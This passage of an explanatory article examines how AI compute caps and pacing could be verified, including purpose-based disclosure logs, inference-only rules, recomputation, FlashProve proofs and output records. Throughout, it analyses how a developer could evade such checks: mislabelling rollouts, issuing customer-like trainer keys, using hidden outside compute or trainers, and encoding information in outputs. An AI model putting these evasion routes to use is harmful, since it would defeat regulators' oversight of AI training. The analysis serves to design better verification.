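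The ledger also uses one price for every GPU-hour, which is unrealistic. Anthropic said that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments and cost significantly more than comparable compute under its longer contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The 77% increase in compute expense that quarter therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic used 77% more compute. If the short-term compute cost twice as much, for example, the $5.0 billion bought as much as $2.5 billion would have under a long contract. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which differ in speed as well as price.

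How a company obtains its chips also affects when it records the expense. Anthropic is increasingly leasing equipment directly, including five-year leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this leasing to an oil company's investment in a new well, because in both cases the company spreads the cost over time. Two identical training runs could produce different expenses in the same quarter if one used leased chips and the other used short-term cloud capacity.

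Another difference is that accounts cover a company over a period, while a compute threshold applies to a model. Anthropic's expense for a quarter covers work on several models at different stages, along with serving existing ones. A model's training total may include compute from earlier quarters or years. To work out that total from the accounts, a regulator would need to know which runs contributed to which model, and a company has no reason to record that in its income statement.

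Financial reports can also contain errors that would be large relative to a compute threshold. Accountants focus on material errors, those big enough to affect an investor's decision, and one rule of thumb sets the cutoff at 0.5% of revenue. For Anthropic's first nine months of 2026, that would be $166 million, enough to pay for 83 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour. If H800s generated rollouts for all those hours at 5% utilisation, they would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An auditor could reasonably ignore an error of that size, but the same amount of compute could determine how a regulator classifies a smaller model.

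Accounts can still help a regulator check a total it obtained another way. If the developer in the ledger reported only the FLOP of its gradient steps but charged 50,000 GPU-hours to R&D, the chips would appear to have run at 8% of their peak. With the rollouts included, the figure is 12%. The comparison would give the regulator a reason to ask how the 50,000 hours were divided between the trainer and the generator, and how many tokens each had processed. It would not prove that anything was missing, because both figures are plausible for reinforcement learning.

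## A proposal to publish compute use by purpose, and the debate over checking inference

Company accounts show what compute cost, but readers can seldom tell from them how much of that compute went to rollouts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish the share of chip time that goes to each purpose, and that an outside auditor check the figures.

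Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. A company might promise to use no more than a fixed share of its compute on capabilities, and its competitors would want proof. In the copy on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by a year.

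The effect of such a cap depends heavily on how companies classify rollouts. Suppose a company spends its whole allowance on reinforcement learning, and rollouts take 75% of those GPU-hours, as in the machine split that Chen and colleagues used. If only gradient steps counted, the company could put 60% of its chips into reinforcement learning and report 15%.

### What the company would log

The company would record every workload in a database, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the type of workload:

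| Workload type | User | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner of the job | Code and datasets, and links to the jobs and AI agents it started |
| External inference (serving customers) | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, "Feeds into training?" |
| Internal inference | Internal key | Model, tokens, transcript, "Feeds into training?", and links to research jobs it launched |
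| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript, and a link to the workload it monitors |

Dean and Larsen list rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the coding agents that staff use. Their proposal also requires a company to classify each workload as capabilities work or not. Capabilities work includes generating data, training better models and any internal inference that serves those ends. A rollout that helps to make a model more capable is therefore logged as internal inference but published as capabilities R&D. Because the published figures count compute by purpose, a company can't lower its capabilities share by pointing out that rollouts run on inference software.

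Some rollouts may be logged in the R&D row instead. In a system like DeepSeek's, generation and training take turns on the same chips, so a company could reasonably log the whole run as one R&D job. The published share would be the same either way, but the R&D row has no field for tokens, so a regulator who wanted the FLOP would need the trainer's records. If a separate generator produced the rollouts, the regulator could calculate the FLOP from the logged tokens.

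### Customer traffic that feeds into training

The answer to "Feeds into training?" is yes for a rollout and usually no for a customer's request. If it is yes for a customer's request, the request is counted in a separate slice of the published figures, which Dean and Larsen label "trained on". This slice covers answers that the company trains on directly, paraphrases and then trains on, or uses in a similar way. For Cursor's live training of Composer, the customers' answers would be counted in this slice and the gradient steps in capabilities R&D.

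When a company logs compute, it may not yet know whether the output will be used for training. If it serves a customer in March and decides in May to train on the conversation, it will already have reported the compute as ordinary serving. It would then have to revise the March report or add the compute to the May one. Either method would work if every company used the same one.

The phrase "in a similar way" is also open to interpretation. A company might study customer conversations to find out where its model fails, then write new reinforcement learning tasks on those subjects. The conversations would have improved the model even though the trainer never processed them.

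### The example disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate the published figures with an imaginary company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities work:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not trained on | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic trained on | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
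| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The proposal does not state the 1%, which is what remains after subtracting the other shares from 100%. It gives the company's total for capabilities as 66% before and 20% after, so the total includes the trained-on slice as well as capabilities R&D. The proposal therefore counts all the compute used to answer those customers as capabilities work. This is stricter than counting only the extra compute, and it gives a company under a cap a reason to train on less customer traffic, or to report less of it.

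The figures are made up, but the low share for customers is plausible. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers accounted for under a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026.

A company might publish these shares every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects outside capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A mislabelled rollout job that used 10% of the compute outside capabilities work would have a 96% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, and one that used 2% would have a 45% chance. If the sample covered only research projects, it would miss rollouts that the company had logged as customer traffic.

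Dean and Larsen suggest that large developers first report compute use by purpose in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires of them. They want the reports to move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures, which would give a company's board a strong reason to check the numbers itself.

### The 6% error and the open definitions

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company under a cap would have good reasons to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though this figure is a forecast rather than a trial result. They write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

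Any such figure depends on two conditions that Lifland (2026) set out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation, and that there is no compute it cannot see. Checking the log more carefully helps only with the first condition. If a company's rollouts run at an outside provider that the auditor doesn't know about, the published shares can be wrong even when the log is accurate.

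The size of the possible error also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 15% might actually be at 21%, which is 40% over the cap. If it is relative to the capabilities share, the true figure would be at most about 16%. Reinforcement learning took about 5% of the GPU-hours behind DeepSeek-R1, so a six-point error could completely hide a programme of that relative size.

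The boundary of capabilities work is less precise than the percentages make it seem. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as compute with any positive effect on capabilities and other R&D as compute with minimal effects, so work with a small positive effect fits both definitions. For example, rollouts that teach a model to refuse criminal requests might also make it slightly better at following instructions. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute counted outside capabilities work. That seems right, and an auditor could check that condition for rollouts by comparing the model's benchmark scores before and after the disputed stage of training.

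How to count idle time is also an open question. Dean and Larsen define idle compute as chips that are switched off or not in use, such as spares and new racks. Reinforcement learning also leaves chips waiting in the middle of a job, for example, when a trainer runs out of rollouts. If a company logged those hours as idle, its capabilities share would fall, even though no other job could have used the chips.

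The shares can also depend on how a company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. If rollouts ran on chips chosen for their memory bandwidth, like the H20, their share would be smaller under a conversion based on arithmetic speed than under one based on bandwidth. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could at least see which conversion a company had chosen.

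### Permitting only inference

An auditor of these reports has to judge what each workload was for. A temporary ban on training would require less judgement. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) suggested a pause during which companies would have to spend all their compute on external inference. If the rule allowed any inference, a company could comply by filling its chips with rollouts, which are also inference.

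Other descriptions of the idea are less careful. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives "This compute is only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that verification might one day make provable. A cluster that only generated rollouts would satisfy the first half of that claim, but it would satisfy the second half only if rollouts didn't count as training.

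Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses a better definition, in which the chips may run inference only from permitted models. Each reinforcement learning update produces new weights that are not on the list of permitted models, so ordinary training would break the rule as soon as the generator loaded the first update.

A developer could still generate useful training data with a permitted model, because the data need not come from the newest version of the policy. The developer could then send that data to a hidden trainer elsewhere without breaking any rule about which weights the chips may run. A verifier therefore has to check what leaves the cluster as well as what runs on it.

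### Recomputing a sample of outputs

One way to check inference is to repeat some of it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a design in which all traffic to and from the developer's machines passes through a device the verifier owns. The device stores a fingerprint of the encrypted traffic, so the developer can't change the record later. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the developer has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts each one.

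Checking only a random sample of outputs keeps the compute needed low. If 1% of a cluster's outputs came from a forbidden model, and recomputation always exposed them, checking 300 random outputs would catch at least one with 95% probability. The number of checks needed is about the same whether the cluster produced a million outputs or a billion.

The match doesn't have to be exact. Models choose tokens partly at random, and chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The verifier can instead measure how surprising each token is, given the permitted model and the recorded random choices. If the recomputation gives a token probability p, the unexplained information is:

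unexplained information = −log₂ p bits

A token with a probability of 99% leaves about 0.014 bits unexplained, and one with a probability of 1% leaves about 6.6. A developer free to choose any of 131,072 tokens could hide 17 bits in each one. The better the recomputation predicts the outputs, the less room a developer has to hide the results of other work in them, such as rollouts from a forbidden policy.

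This limits hidden messages inside the answers, but the answers still leave the cluster. If a permitted model solves a maths problem, the recomputation will predict the solution perfectly, and the recipient can train a model on it.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* combines recomputation with other measures, including frequent memory wipes, which would erase new weights before a developer could finish uploading them. The wipes might work less well against systems like ROSE, which send only the changed weights and so upload faster. But each wipe would also delete all the earlier changes, so the developer would have to send increasingly large updates as training went on.

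### Cryptographic proofs and FlashProve

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to that model. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The verifier checks the proof against the fingerprint without learning anything else about the weights.

Until recently, cryptographic proofs of inference were far too slow for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and they propose a method based on sampling that needs less computation.

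Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve could prove the same number in about nine seconds. Checking a proof takes around 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

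Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it, so a provider could not practically prove every answer. Proving a random 1% of its answers would add 70–95% to its GPU time. Proving 0.1% would add 7–10%, which a regulator might reasonably demand. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it had to prove. Otherwise, it could use the permitted model only for those.

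Developers have their own reasons to want such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that verifiable inference can protect a model against insiders and tampering. Anthropic lists compliance with pacing rules among the possible uses, but calls the work "intermediate progress".

Like recomputation, a proof shows which weights produced an answer, but not whether the answer went to a customer or to a trainer. Proofs also cover only the answers they come with, so they don't show that the chips did nothing else. Modern processors can also certify which software they are running, but that wouldn't distinguish rollouts from customer requests, because both can run on the same inference engine.

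### Whether to start with inference

Larsen and Dean's proposal might gain a year, which they recommend using to put in place a longer-term policy plan, AI 2040. According to Lui, AI 2040 proposes verifying inference first and training later.

The case for this order is largely practical. A verifier can fairly easily repeat inference from a fixed list of models, but to verify training it has to establish that a changing model stayed within agreed limits. Speed is another reason. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked around its measures, unless AI greatly sped up the research. Governments could use that time to develop better checks.

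Inference checks could also make a pause in training less disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who is not an expert in the field, writes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, and verification would let them restart.

Lui cautions against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification. That approach suits a complete pause, while training verification would let some training continue under agreed limits. Lui does not dismiss inference-only verification or argue for going straight to training verification, which is arguably harder.

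Reinforcement learning is a good reason to take the caution seriously. Once a treaty permits some training, a list of permitted models is no longer enough, because a legitimate run produces new weights every few minutes. A FLOP limit would also need a rule for counting rollouts, and the verifier would need records that connect the generator to the trainer, neither of which governments will have if they have prepared only for inference.

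*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, is not enough between rivals like the United States and China. It proposes monitoring the machines physically and checking network traffic by redundant recomputation, then moving to cryptographic proofs if those become practical. Dean and Larsen's published shares are also totals, so they would be much more convincing if individual workloads were checked too.

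### Evidence that separates rollouts from serving

The model version is the easiest evidence to verify. A policy's weights change far more often during training than those of a model that serves customers, and FlashProve, though only a prototype, can tie an output to particular weights in a very large model. The version can't distinguish training from customer use when a company trains on live traffic, as Cursor does, because the policy is also the model serving customers. Checking the version also can't reveal whether an approved model is generating training data.

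Rules about model versions can unintentionally affect rollouts. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss a rule that would let companies use only models above a certain age for AI research. They rate compute caps as similarly good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. In reinforcement learning, the policy is often only minutes old, so such a rule would stop training unless it exempted rollouts.

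Recording who made the request is easier, since companies already issue keys to control access and send bills. But the company issues the keys itself and could give its trainer one that looks like a customer's. An auditor could compare the accounts with payments and look for users who request 16 answers to every question. These are ordinary auditing methods, but Dean and Larsen's scheme for applying them to a whole company is still only a design.

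Records of where the output went are the most direct evidence of whether inference was used for training, but also the least tested. Cursor's crash-recovery files show that such records can exist. A "Feeds into training?" field would extend this kind of record to every request, but the company fills it in. Recording network traffic lets an outsider check independently where output goes, but only up to the edge of the cluster. Beyond that, an apparent customer could pass the answers to a trainer, and Lifland warns that research by externally deployed models could return to the company in a similar way. An auditor who finds an answer in a trainer's batch knows it was used for training, but one who doesn't must still rule out every trainer whose logs are missing.
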